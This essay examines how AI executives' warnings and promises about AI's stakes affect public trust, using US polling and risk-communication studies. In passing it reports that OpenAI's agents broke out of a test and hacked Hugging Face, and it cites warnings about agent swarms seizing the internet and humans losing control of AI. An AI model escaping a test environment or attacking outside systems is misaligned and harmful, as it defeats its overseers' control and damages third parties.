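# How AI companies talk about civilizational stakes, and what it does to public trust

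## What do AI companies tell the public about the stakes?

The companies that build the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, run ordinary advertising for their products. Some of their leaders also predict that AI will cure most diseases, and some of the same people warn that it could put a large share of office workers out of a job, or even wipe out humanity. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a very strange set of dynamics" for a company to say, "You should be worried about where the technology we're building is going." He had spent that same day onstage promoting how well Anthropic's technology could write code.

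Amodei complained that people do not believe the warning and that critics put it down to hype. Capital Brief's opinion piece *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the founders told everyone their product might replace them or worse and now seem baffled that people believed them. People who believe the warning may think worse of the company for it. So whether such talk earns a company more trust than plain statements about what its product does for users depends a good deal on what one means by trust and which kind of talk one has in mind.

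### Three kinds of message

Risk communication is the study and practice of talking about hazards. *Improving Risk Communication*, a 1989 report by the Committee on Risk Perception and Communication for the US National Research Council, defines it as "an interactive process of exchange of information and opinion" among people, groups and institutions. The report distinguishes this process from a single risk message, which may go only one way, from an expert to everyone else. It considers communication successful when the people involved understand the matter better and feel adequately informed within the limits of what is known, even if they still disagree with the source.

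By that standard, a chief executive's interview is a risk message, which is only one part of risk communication. A company could even do well on the committee's measure and lose trust as a result, since people who understand a danger better may reasonably think less of the firm that creates it.

Much of what AI companies publish about the stakes consists of mission-level messages, which are public statements about what the technology will do to humanity or civilization. Those about benefits are grand promises, such as Amodei's (2026) claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Those about dangers are catastrophic warnings, such as Amodei's fear in the same essay that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could become capable of taking over the entire internet through a network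 of hijacked computers.

A concrete message concerns a specific use, harm or safeguard that listeners can relate to their own lives. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article in Fortune, summarizes an analysis of US labor data that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, published in July 2026. McCrory compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Anthropic's model Claude to automate with workers in less exposed jobs. He found that unemployment in the first group had not worsened relative to the second, though hiring of young workers in exposed roles had softened. A 24-year-old technical writer can compare these findings with what is happening at work.

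Some messages are hard to classify as concrete or catastrophic. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. This message is concrete because it describes a specific safeguard against specific misuse, although few people have any experience to compare it with. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), the company added a general warning that the risks will grow with the models' capabilities unless developers and society act. Warnings of mass unemployment are also hard to classify, because each listener thinks of one job, but their society-wide scale makes them catastrophic.

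Grand promises and catastrophic warnings also share the premise that the product is, or soon will be, enormously powerful. A skeptic can therefore hear a warning as a sales pitch, and the suspicion of hype that Amodei met in 2025 could arise without any assumption of bad faith. Concrete messages depend on this premise much less. McCrory, for example, explained the calm labor market by saying that AI's abilities remain "stubbornly jagged", strong at some tasks and weak at others.

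### From a founding mission to the Security Council

OpenAI spoke publicly of both the benefits and the dangers of AI from the start. When OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company, its founders said its goal was to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". They also wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could benefit society, and just as hard to imagine how much it could do harm "if built or used incorrectly". Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-chair and later its chief executive, was blunter at a conference that year. He said, possibly as a joke, that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and added that there would be great companies in the meantime.

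OpenAI revised the formal wording of its mission over the following years. The software developer Simon Willison compared the versions and found that in 2018 the organization dropped a passage about wanting to share its plans and capabilities openly. In 2020 it shortened "humanity as a whole" to "humanity". The mission still included the aim of benefiting humanity, but no longer included the promise of openness, which was the part outsiders could have checked.

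The best-known warning of catastrophe came in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published a statement consisting of a single 22-word sentence. Its signers said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", along with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, as well as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed. The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* noted that Meta was absent.

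The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence. According to its web page, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organizers kept the statement short to open up discussion and create common knowledge that a growing number of experts took such risks seriously. The sentence doesn't specify a mechanism, a date, a probability or who should reduce the risk, so people who disagreed about all of these could still sign it. This produced a long list of signatories but left the public with very little to evaluate apart from their names.

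The extinction statement carried weight mainly because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists the three chief executives first among the notable signatories. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* opens with a group of industry leaders warning about technology "they were building". The newspaper counted more than 350 signers.

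In May 2025, Amodei gave a more specific warning, telling Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He combined the warning with a promise, describing a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10 percent a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". People can check a forecast this specific against events. US unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, which is no sign of the predicted surge, but the period Amodei gave runs to 2030.

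By the middle of 2026 the tone on jobs had softened. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) quotes Altman as "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level jobs would have disappeared by then. But the softening was uneven and did not last. Lichtenberg recounts that in June Amodei was again arguing that significant and enduring job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

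By September the gravest warnings were back. Altman acknowledged that AI could go "very badly", according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), and Amodei called for the industry to slow down. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that executives from three leading AI companies briefed the United Nations Security Council on September 23. Altman and Amodei attended, and ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both warned about humans losing control of AI systems. Unlike the 2023 sentence, these warnings had a specific incident behind them. Over the summer OpenAI had disclosed that a swarm of its agents broke out of a test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Amodei based part of his September argument on that incident and proposed a three-step plan,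 beginning with outside evaluators working inside the companies.

### Trust, and four things that resemble it

Trust in a company is the willingness to rely on it because one judges it competent, honest and concerned for others. These three parts come from Peters, Covello and McCallum (1997), who proposed in *The Determinants of Trust and Credibility in Environmental Risk Communication* that trust depends on how people perceive a source's knowledge and expertise, openness and honesty, and concern and care. Their survey data supported the idea, but it may not fully apply to AI because the survey dates from the 1990s and dealt with environmental risk. Survey answers can also show that these judgments are correlated without showing how any particular message affects them.

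Still, the division is useful because one message can raise one part of trust and lower another. A reader might think OpenAI more honest for publishing its disclosure about Hugging Face but less competent for letting the incident happen. That reader would have trouble answering if asked only whether they trust OpenAI more or less.

How much people use a product is weak evidence of how much they trust the company that makes it. In May 2026, Axios relayed reports that Microsoft was winding down some of its licenses for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because of cost. Nothing in the story suggests that anyone at Microsoft had come to think Anthropic was dishonest. An employee may also use a chatbot every day without trusting the company behind it, because their employer pays for it and expects them to use it.

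Liking a brand is different again. Someone can find a chatbot charming and still refuse to tell it anything about a medical problem.

Credibility is how far an audience believes a particular statement from a particular speaker. McCrory's findings, for example, rest partly on figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, so a reader who distrusts Anthropic entirely could still accept the unemployment comparison because of the government data.

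Support for regulation is perhaps the easiest poll result to misread. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that Altman and Amodei have both said the most powerful models need regulation and independent testing before release. People who want strict rules give the same answer in a poll whether they are taking the two men's advice or seeking protection from them.

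People can believe an AI executive's warning and, because they believe it, want to rely on him less. The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) responded this way to Amodei's September essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agreed emphatically with the essay's claim that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, then pointed out that Anthropic was winning this race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He concluded that people should take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power". Karpf is only one reader, and he often dissects technology executives' manifestos, so his opinion of Amodei may not have been high before he read the essay. His response shows that this position is coherent, but it would take polls and experiments to find out how common it is among the public.

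### Who is listening

An AI company has at least five audiences: the people and firms that use its products, voters, investors, possible recruits, and officials. OpenAI's founders had recruits in mind as early as 2015, when they described their goal and structure and hoped "this is what matters most to the best in the field". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that he urges them to say so to the companies they turned down. By his account, those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and something similar sometimes happens with customers or the media. Amodei is an interested party and gives no figures, but his account explains why a chief executive might think that talking about danger helps the company.

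In an autumn 2026 story carried by ABC News, an Associated Press reporter asked what the companies stood to gain from their warnings and pointed to the US midterm elections and the leading laboratories' planned stock market listings. Steve Dowling, a podcast host who discusses corporate communication, had already told Axios that executives' predictions were "part fundraising" (*AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric*, 2026).

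Companies cannot easily keep these audiences apart. In early September 2026, Altman gave an interview to a news site, spoke at a summit of technology ministers and previewed a new model for important customers. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), which anyone could read, includes remarks from all three occasions, among them "The next generation of models are going to be sobering for everybody." An official will probably take this as a reason to prepare. A customer learns that a much better product is coming, and an investor may expect growth. A voter already worried about work could take it as a threat, and a young researcher might conclude that OpenAI is where the important things will happen.

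A company cannot avoid this problem by giving each audience a different message, because people can compare the messages. In May 2026 Amodei, appearing alongside the head of JPMorgan Chase, told a financial-services briefing in New York that when AI automates 90 percent of a job, the remaining tenth expands to fill people's time and multiplies their output. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, immediately noted the change of story. Later that month another Anthropic co-founder, Chris Olah, told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale". By July, when McCrory's analysis was also out, Lichtenberg described the company as "publicly straddling two positions". The Committee on Risk Perception and Communication had listed earlier positions that do not support the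 current message among the reasons people doubt a source's accuracy. Anthropic's executives might fairly reply that the future of work is uncertain and that colleagues can disagree about it, but people who see only the headlines have little way to tell honest disagreement from a message tailored to its audience.

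## How much does the public trust AI companies?

Most Americans have little trust in AI companies, although the exact share depends on what pollsters ask them to trust the companies with. In the largest survey, commissioned by Anthropic (2026), YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use, compared with 20 percent for the federal government and 43 percent for independent experts. AI companies scored lowest of all the institutions in the survey. Anthropic has a stake in the answer, but it had no obvious reason to want this result, which makes the result a little easier to believe.

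Milder survey questions produce higher trust figures. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8 percent had a great deal or quite a bit, 25 percent had some, and 59 percent had not too much or none. In May, Gallup and Bentley University asked 3,270 adults about businesses in general, most of which use AI but don't build it. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that 27 percent trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on September 30, reports that 24 percent had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45 percent had none.

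Even the ranking of institutions changes with the question. On May 6, the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,048 adults who could be trusted to use AI responsibly. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results as net trust, the share who trust an institution minus the share who distrust it. AI companies scored -14 and the federal government -28, the reverse of their order in Anthropic's survey. The two surveys may not contradict each other, because someone can expect a federal agency to misuse AI and still prefer that elected officials, not companies, decide how it develops.

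Only 12 percent of Morning Consult's respondents agreed that AI companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, but only 28 percent agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies. A third agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk. Morning Consult did not ask whether the companies exaggerate the risks, so we can't tell from its figures how many Americans think they do.

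### What people think of AI itself

Americans also view the technology more negatively than positively. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that chose respondents at random, leaving out online panels that anyone can join. Anthropic's survey would not qualify because YouGov's panel consists of volunteers, and even a huge sample doesn't correct for that.

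All five polls showed more negative than positive views, but the wording made a large difference. In June, Pew found that 52 percent of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent were equally concerned and excited. Ipsos offered no middle answer when it polled 2,545 adults in October. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good. The same people split almost evenly when asked whether AI was good or bad for them personally.

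Polls of favorability vary too. In March, Smith's *Poll* (2026), for NBC News, reported that 46 percent of registered voters felt negative about AI and 26 percent felt positive, and that 57 percent thought its risks outweighed its benefits. But Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that views of AI in early October were 46 percent favorable and 45 percent unfavorable.

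The figures on extinction range even more widely. Quinnipiac asked in September how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned. When Ipsos asked about the level of risk, 33 percent called the risk of human extinction high. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, in which 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6 percent of all the voters polled named AI as one of their top two issues.

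Quinnipiac's September results also bear on Karpf's position that people can take a warning seriously and trust the person giving it less. In the poll, 73 percent of respondents were concerned about human survival and 74 percent expressed little or no trust in AI leaders, so at least 47 percent must have held both views. This overlap does not show that they believed the leaders' warnings, because some may have worried about extinction long before any chief executive mentioned it.

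### Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

Anthropic ranked No. 15 in the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly reputation ranking of the most visible brands in America, while OpenAI ranked No. 68. Anthropic warns about danger at least as loudly as OpenAI, which suggests that such warnings don't ruin a company's reputation. Anthropic's conduct could have earned it some of that reputation. Axios (2026) notes that the Trump administration was furious with the company that year for refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

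Anthropic's advantage is much smaller in Morning Consult's tracking. In March and April, 17 percent of adults trusted Anthropic and 9 percent distrusted it, compared with 32 and 23 percent for OpenAI. Their net scores were nearly equal, at +8 for Anthropic and +9 for OpenAI. The main difference is that 73 percent had no opinion of Anthropic, compared with 44 percent for OpenAI. Among people with an opinion, about 65 percent trusted Anthropic and 58 percent trusted OpenAI. Anthropic's good reputation may therefore come from a fairly small group who follow the industry.

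Meta was absent from the 2023 extinction statement, yet 30 percent of adults distrusted Meta AI, the highest share for any of the ten brands, and its net trust fell 5 points in a year. Among the companies whose chief executives signed, net trust rose 6 points for Google's Gemini and 1.4 for Anthropic, and fell 2.2 for OpenAI. These comparisons count against any simple rule that warnings reduce trust, but ten brands with very different products and histories can't show that warnings increase it either.

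### Did the warnings come before the distrust?

Axios states that AI executives' predictions of job disruption "are fueling Americans' apprehension". If so, public opinion of AI should worsen after the warnings. Several pollsters have repeated their questions often enough to allow a rough check. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) gives Pew's figures from 2021 onward, and *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026) compares its results with those from April 2025.

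| Source | Measure | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues; Roser for 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll; Quinnipiac University Poll for September | AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
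| Laughlin | Average net trust in ten AI brands, in points | 6.2 (January 2025), 12.1 (October 2025), 8.5 (April 2026) |

The strongest evidence that the warnings reduced trust is a 14-point rise in concern about AI in Pew's surveys between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, a period that includes the extinction statement. But that period also includes the first months of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, when millions of people first tried such a system. Concern then stayed almost flat for three years while the warnings continued. Gallup's measure improved between 2023 and 2025, and trust in businesses' use of AI rose for two years before slipping from 31 to 27 percent in 2026. The surveys therefore don't show the steady decline in trust that we would expect if the continuing warnings were wearing it down.

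Perhaps only warnings about jobs affect public trust. Amodei made his prediction about entry-level office work in May 2025, and Quinnipiac's largest rise was between polls taken before and after that date. Gallup's results for adults under 30, the people whose jobs Amodei said were in danger, also fit. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of them who trust businesses' use of AI fell from 30 to 20 percent, and the share who expect AI to reduce jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent.

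But Morning Consult's monthly brand scores kept rising after the prediction and peaked five months later. Laughlin connects the later fall with layoffs that technology companies attributed to AI, mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, and deepfakes. Young adults applying for the exposed jobs in which McCrory found that hiring had softened also had reason to worry, even if they had never heard from Amodei.

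September 2026 brought the gravest warnings so far, but public opinion barely changed. Quinnipiac's harm figure was 2 points lower than in March. Navigator Research found that AI's net favorability rose from -9 in September to +1 in early October. In February, Pew had found that 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported 64 percent in an October AP-NORC poll, though from a different question. Opinion may take more than a few weeks to change, and Navigator's increase could be partly chance. Still, the autumn figures are some evidence against the view that these warnings have a strong effect.

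### Who distrusts AI companies

Trust is highest in many poorer countries and lowest in several rich English-speaking ones. In Morning Consult's survey of 28 countries, net trust in ChatGPT was 80.4 points in Nigeria, 72.5 in India and 55.5 in Brazil, but only 18.0 in the United States, 11.2 in the United Kingdom, 6.7 in Australia and 3.0 in Canada. Laughlin concludes that distrust is almost entirely confined to the English-speaking developed world. That seems overstated, because Sweden and the Netherlands scored about 10, below both the United Kingdom and the United States.

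It is hard to tell from this pattern whether the companies' rhetoric reduces trust. American executives mostly speak in English to American media, so their warnings may reach Canadians and Australians more fully than Brazilians. But wealth, the job market and trust in government also differ between these countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which 31 percent of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54 percent. People who doubt that anyone will restrain a company have good reason to be more wary of it.

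In the United States, Democrats are now more wary of AI than Republicans, which reverses the earlier pattern. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). The parties were level by June 2025, and a year later 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows a similar shift in confidence in companies. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence rose from 59 to 65 percent among Democrats and fell from 60 to 53 percent among Republicans.

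OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's partisan gap in 2026 was 1 point. Both parties had heard the same executives, but the presidency had changed hands, and Axios suggests that President Trump's embrace of AI may have reassured some of his supporters.

Higher earners also trust AI companies more. Morning Consult found that net trust in AI companies to use AI responsibly was +11 among people earning at least $100,000 and -22 among those earning under $50,000.

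People who use AI heavily trust its makers more. About 6 percent of Anthropic's respondents used AI every day both at work and at home, and they were more trusting of every institution in the survey. They were also disproportionately young, male, urban and college-educated, and most said they liked to adopt new technology early, so they may well have been more trusting before they used AI. Across the whole population, trust has not risen with use. Pew's figure for chatbot use rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, perhaps partly because the wording changed, while the share lacking confidence in AI companies stayed at 59 percent. Adults under 30 are among the keenest users, yet Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that 55 percent of them are now more concerned than excited about AI.

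People can trust AI companies and still want rules for AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a national survey from 2023 and found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support slowing or banning AI. Anthropic's heaviest users were also less keen on slowing it, but 74 percent of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71 percent of everyone.

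### Jobs, data centers and the memory of social media

Fear of job loss is the most obvious rival explanation. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) found that 71 percent expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. But this fear is hard to separate from what executives say. In March, Quinnipiac found that 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30 percent of employed people were very or somewhat concerned about their own jobs becoming obsolete. In Anthropic's survey, 70 percent of people who did not use AI worried about job loss, compared with 54 percent of those who used it at work every day. Many people seem to have learned of the danger secondhand, from other people or from news that includes executives' predictions.

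Opposition to data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, has much less to do with how companies talk about humanity's future. In March, a Quinnipiac poll found that 65 percent of respondents opposed having one built in their community and 24 percent supported it. Among the opponents, 72 percent cited electricity costs as a reason and 64 percent cited water use. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that worry about AI's environmental impact grew over the previous year.

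People's earlier experience with technology companies may have led them to distrust AI companies. Anthropic notes that the most common fears in its survey all have precedents, such as misinformation on social media and dependence on smartphones. In Morning Consult's data on 198 brand categories, average distrust among people aware of the brands is 25.5 percent for AI and 25.4 percent for social media. Meta AI is the only AI brand that most people who don't use AI have an opinion about, which Laughlin attributes to the prominence of Facebook and Meta. The similar levels of distrust don't establish that social media caused the distrust of AI.

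### Why the polls can't settle the cause

The figures above do not compare people who heard an executive's warning with people who did not. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because people who follow AI closely enough to hear the warnings also hear about layoffs, hacks and new medicines. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, against 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more excited about AI, by 44 percent to 12 percent. People who pay more attention to AI seem to feel both more concern and more excitement about it.

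Warnings also tend to coincide with the events that prompt them. Amodei's September essay drew on the Hugging Face attack, so a person who became more fearful that month could have been reacting to either. Public opinion can also affect what executives say. Those who read unfavorable polls about jobs may soften their predictions, as several did in mid-2026.

Rhetoric may have affected trust even though the trend is flat, because opposite movements can cancel out. Pew's figure was 59 percent in both 2024 and 2026 only because Democrats lost confidence while Republicans gained it. Warnings could also have lowered trust in the companies by several points over those two years while useful products raised it by the same amount. To isolate the effect of a warning, researchers would have to show it to some people chosen at random, withhold it from others, and ask both groups how much they trust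 the company.

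## How does a message change trust in the company that sends it?

For decades, psychologists have randomly assigned people to receive different messages from mayoral candidates or sellers of winter jackets. Other researchers have surveyed the public about nuclear power, toxic chemicals and genetically modified food. Almost none of this work concerned AI, but it gives a fair idea of how listeners respond to a message like Amodei's.

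A catastrophic warning can make people think a product is more dangerous and also change their opinion of the company, possibly for the better. If a drug company announces that its new painkiller can damage the liver, a patient might think the company honest and still stop taking the pills. But people can't escape a danger to humanity by canceling their AI subscriptions, so those who believe the warning still depend on the company and have more reason to ask what sort of company it is.

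### Saying what listeners don't expect

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) studied what happens when a speaker argues against an apparent interest. According to *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978), participants read about a small western town whose main company had to change how it disposed of its waste. A drastic change could put the company in financial trouble, and a gradual one could permanently pollute a river. A lawyer running for mayor argued for protecting the river. The lawyer had past ties to either industrial or environmental interests, and spoke either to company workers or to environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

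The speech was more persuasive when the lawyer's past or the audience led people to expect the opposite position. If the lawyer had always sided with environmentalists, participants thought the speech was sincere but one-sided, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. If the lawyer was telling environmentalists what they wanted to hear, participants also doubted the lawyer's sincerity, which the researchers called a reporting bias. When neither bias could explain the speech, participants were more inclined to think that the facts about the river supported it.

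Listeners can have either suspicion about AI executives. Someone who knows that OpenAI's founders were already writing about AI's potential for harm in 2015 may think they are sincere but preoccupied. Listeners who think the predictions are meant to raise money will suspect a reporting bias, meaning that the executives aren't saying what they really believe. A warning therefore gains credibility as a statement against interest only among listeners who think it goes against the company's interest, and many don't.

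Wood ran a follow-up in which 288 students read an interview with a fictional student, Jim H., about restricting pornography on campus. Jim always disagreed with the reader. When his position was unexpected given his views on free speech, readers judged him less biased and thought the evidence had influenced him more, though they found him no more sincere. They also remembered fewer of his arguments, perhaps because they had already learned what they needed from the surprise. It is unclear whether the surprise changed their opinions, because the effect was weak and the thesis reports it in opposite directions in the results and the discussion.

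Survey research on environmental hazards led to a similar conclusion. Peters and colleagues, who divide trust into expertise, honesty and concern, used statistical models to study what raises trust and credibility, and found that defying a negative stereotype was key. If so, different speakers should gain from different things. People who think a chemical company is expert but indifferent might be moved by a sign of concern, but more proof of its expertise won't move them much. A campaign group with a reputation for caring a lot and knowing little would gain more by getting its chemistry right, and a government agency that people think is secretive would gain by publishing its records.

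The stereotype of an AI company is less settled. A grave warning defies it for people who think the companies downplay the risks, but confirms it for people who think the industry produces hype. The second group would be more surprised by a deflating message, such as McCrory's about the unevenness of AI's abilities. The surprise of a grave warning must also wear off. An executive who signed the extinction statement in May 2023 may have startled people, but by the autumn of 2026 anyone following the industry expected its leaders to talk this way.

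Many people hear a company's message and reasons to suspect it at the same time, because they get both from the news. In a telephone survey of 3,129 residents of six communities with toxic hazards, local media were the most common source of information (McCallum, Hammond and Covello, 1991, *Communicating about Environmental Risks*). A reporter who mentions a company's planned stock market listing alongside its warning gives readers a reason to discount the warning.

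### When admitting a fault helps, and when it harms

A two-sided message states drawbacks as well as benefits. Advertising researchers explain its appeal much as Eagly, Wood and Chaiken explained the mayoral speech. A customer who hears only praise can attribute it to the company's wish to sell. That wish doesn't explain why the company would admit a drawback, so the customer is more willing to believe the praise that comes with the admission. Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis, which pooled earlier experiments, found that two-sided advertisements are more credible than one-sided ones. In 2007 Eisend compared several explanations and found that the one these researchers give fitted the data best.

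Hernandez, Costa Filho and Strano (2022), in *When transparency pays off*, tested who responds when an advertisement admits a weakness. They showed 140 business students in Brazil one of two advertisements for an unfamiliar cable television service. Both claimed the best price in the market, but one first admitted that the service did not have the most high-definition channels. The admission made the advertisement more credible only to students who scored above 4.57 on a seven-point scale of skepticism toward advertising, about 65 percent of the group. It increased willingness to buy only among the most skeptical 39 percent. Less skeptical students believed both versions equally, and the skeptics believed the version with the admission about as much as everyone else did.

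This looks encouraging for AI companies, since most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of those companies. But a more credible message is not always more persuasive. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) analyzed 107 studies with 20,111 participants that compared one-sided and two-sided messages, and found an average difference of almost zero (a correlation of -0.002). O'Keefe and Hoeken estimated that the true effect in any new study would probably lie between -0.28 and 0.27, so an admission could modestly help or hurt, and nobody could tell in advance which. They left out Eisend's meta-analysis because it counted several results from the same participants or messages separately, which gives some studies too much weight.

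The two findings are compatible because Eisend's concerns how much people believe an advertisement, while O'Keefe and Hoeken's concerns whether a message changes their beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behavior. A customer can think the cable company is more honest and still notice that it has fewer channels. On average, the gain and the loss seem to cancel out.

The effect of admitting a fault depends on how important the fault is. Hernandez and colleagues chose a fault of moderate importance because earlier research suggested that admitting a trivial one adds no credibility, while admitting a serious one can hurt the product's reputation more than the honesty helps it. An airline might gain by admitting that its meals are dull, but not by admitting that its planes may crash, even if passengers admired its honesty.

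Whether the speaker answers the objection also matters. O'Keefe and Hoeken found that two-sided messages that raise a drawback without refuting it are on average slightly less persuasive than one-sided messages. Hernandez and colleagues cite studies outside advertising in which two-sided messages that refuted the objection made people with strong beliefs more open to the other side on gun control, vaccination and genetically modified crops.

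A catastrophic warning is unlikely to work as a helpful admission, partly because it concerns the most important fault a product could have. The extinction statement of 2023 also left the objection unanswered, because it proposed no way to reduce the risk. Amodei's essay of September 2026 included a three-step plan, but a plan doesn't fully refute the objection, because it concedes that the danger is real. The advertising experiments also differ greatly from this case. They mostly measure whether people would buy something, and a student choosing a jacket has very little at stake.

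Reminding people of a commercial motive is riskier than admitting a fault. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* combined 61 papers on how readers respond when they learn that someone paid for the content. On average, disclosure lowered credibility, worsened opinions of the source and attitudes toward the brand, and increased resistance. A chief executive who volunteers that the company profits from selling AI is being honest, but the audience may then attribute everything else the executive says to that motive.

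### Shared values and past performance

People who say they trust a company can mean that they think its values resemble their own, or that they count on it because of how it has performed. *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model* (Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher, 2003) calls the first "trust" and the second "confidence." A passenger who has taken the same train for years has confidence that it will arrive, and needn't know or care what the railway's directors believe in. The study applied the model to the risks of electromagnetic fields in a 2002 telephone survey of 1,313 Swiss residents.

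Trust and confidence both make people more willing to cooperate, for instance by accepting a nearby hazard. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* (2021), a technical report that summarizes the model, stresses that trust also affects confidence. People who think a company shares their values judge its record more generously. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face could therefore count in its favor with readers who already thought it cared about the public, and against it with those who didn't.

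If the model is right, concrete and mission-level messages should affect trust in different ways. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters can check a concrete message against the chatbot's performance. Someone who hears a warning about human extinction has no such record to check, and must rely mostly on whether the speaker seems to want the same things they do. An executive who talks gravely about protecting humanity may seem to share the listener's values, but the same speech also draws attention to the possibility that he doesn't, as Amodei's essay did for Karpf.

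Studies conflict on when trust most affects how much risk people see in a hazard. In 2000 Siegrist and Cvetkovich reported that people who trusted the authorities saw less risk, but only if they felt they knew little about the hazard. Since few people feel they understand advanced AI, trust would be especially important there if that result held. But the study had only 90 participants, all students. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated it with 1,070 people and 33 hazards, and their results contradicted it. In analyses they had not planned in advance, people seemed to rely more on trust if they felt they had too little personal control over a hazard, especially one they had experience of.

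Hardly anyone feels in control of what AI companies build, so this explanation also predicts that trust matters for AI. But in earlier studies by some of the same researchers, lack of control made people rely more on their trust in authorities and no more on their trust in industry. Fear of AI might then lead people to look to the government without changing how much they rely on the companies.

Most of this evidence also comes from surveys, and *Trust and Risk Perception* (Siegrist, 2021) points out that surveys provide little evidence about cause. People who trust nuclear operators see less danger in nuclear power, but they may trust the operators because they were never very worried about it. A company that hopes to calm people by winning their trust could therefore be confusing cause and effect.

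### Losing trust and gaining it

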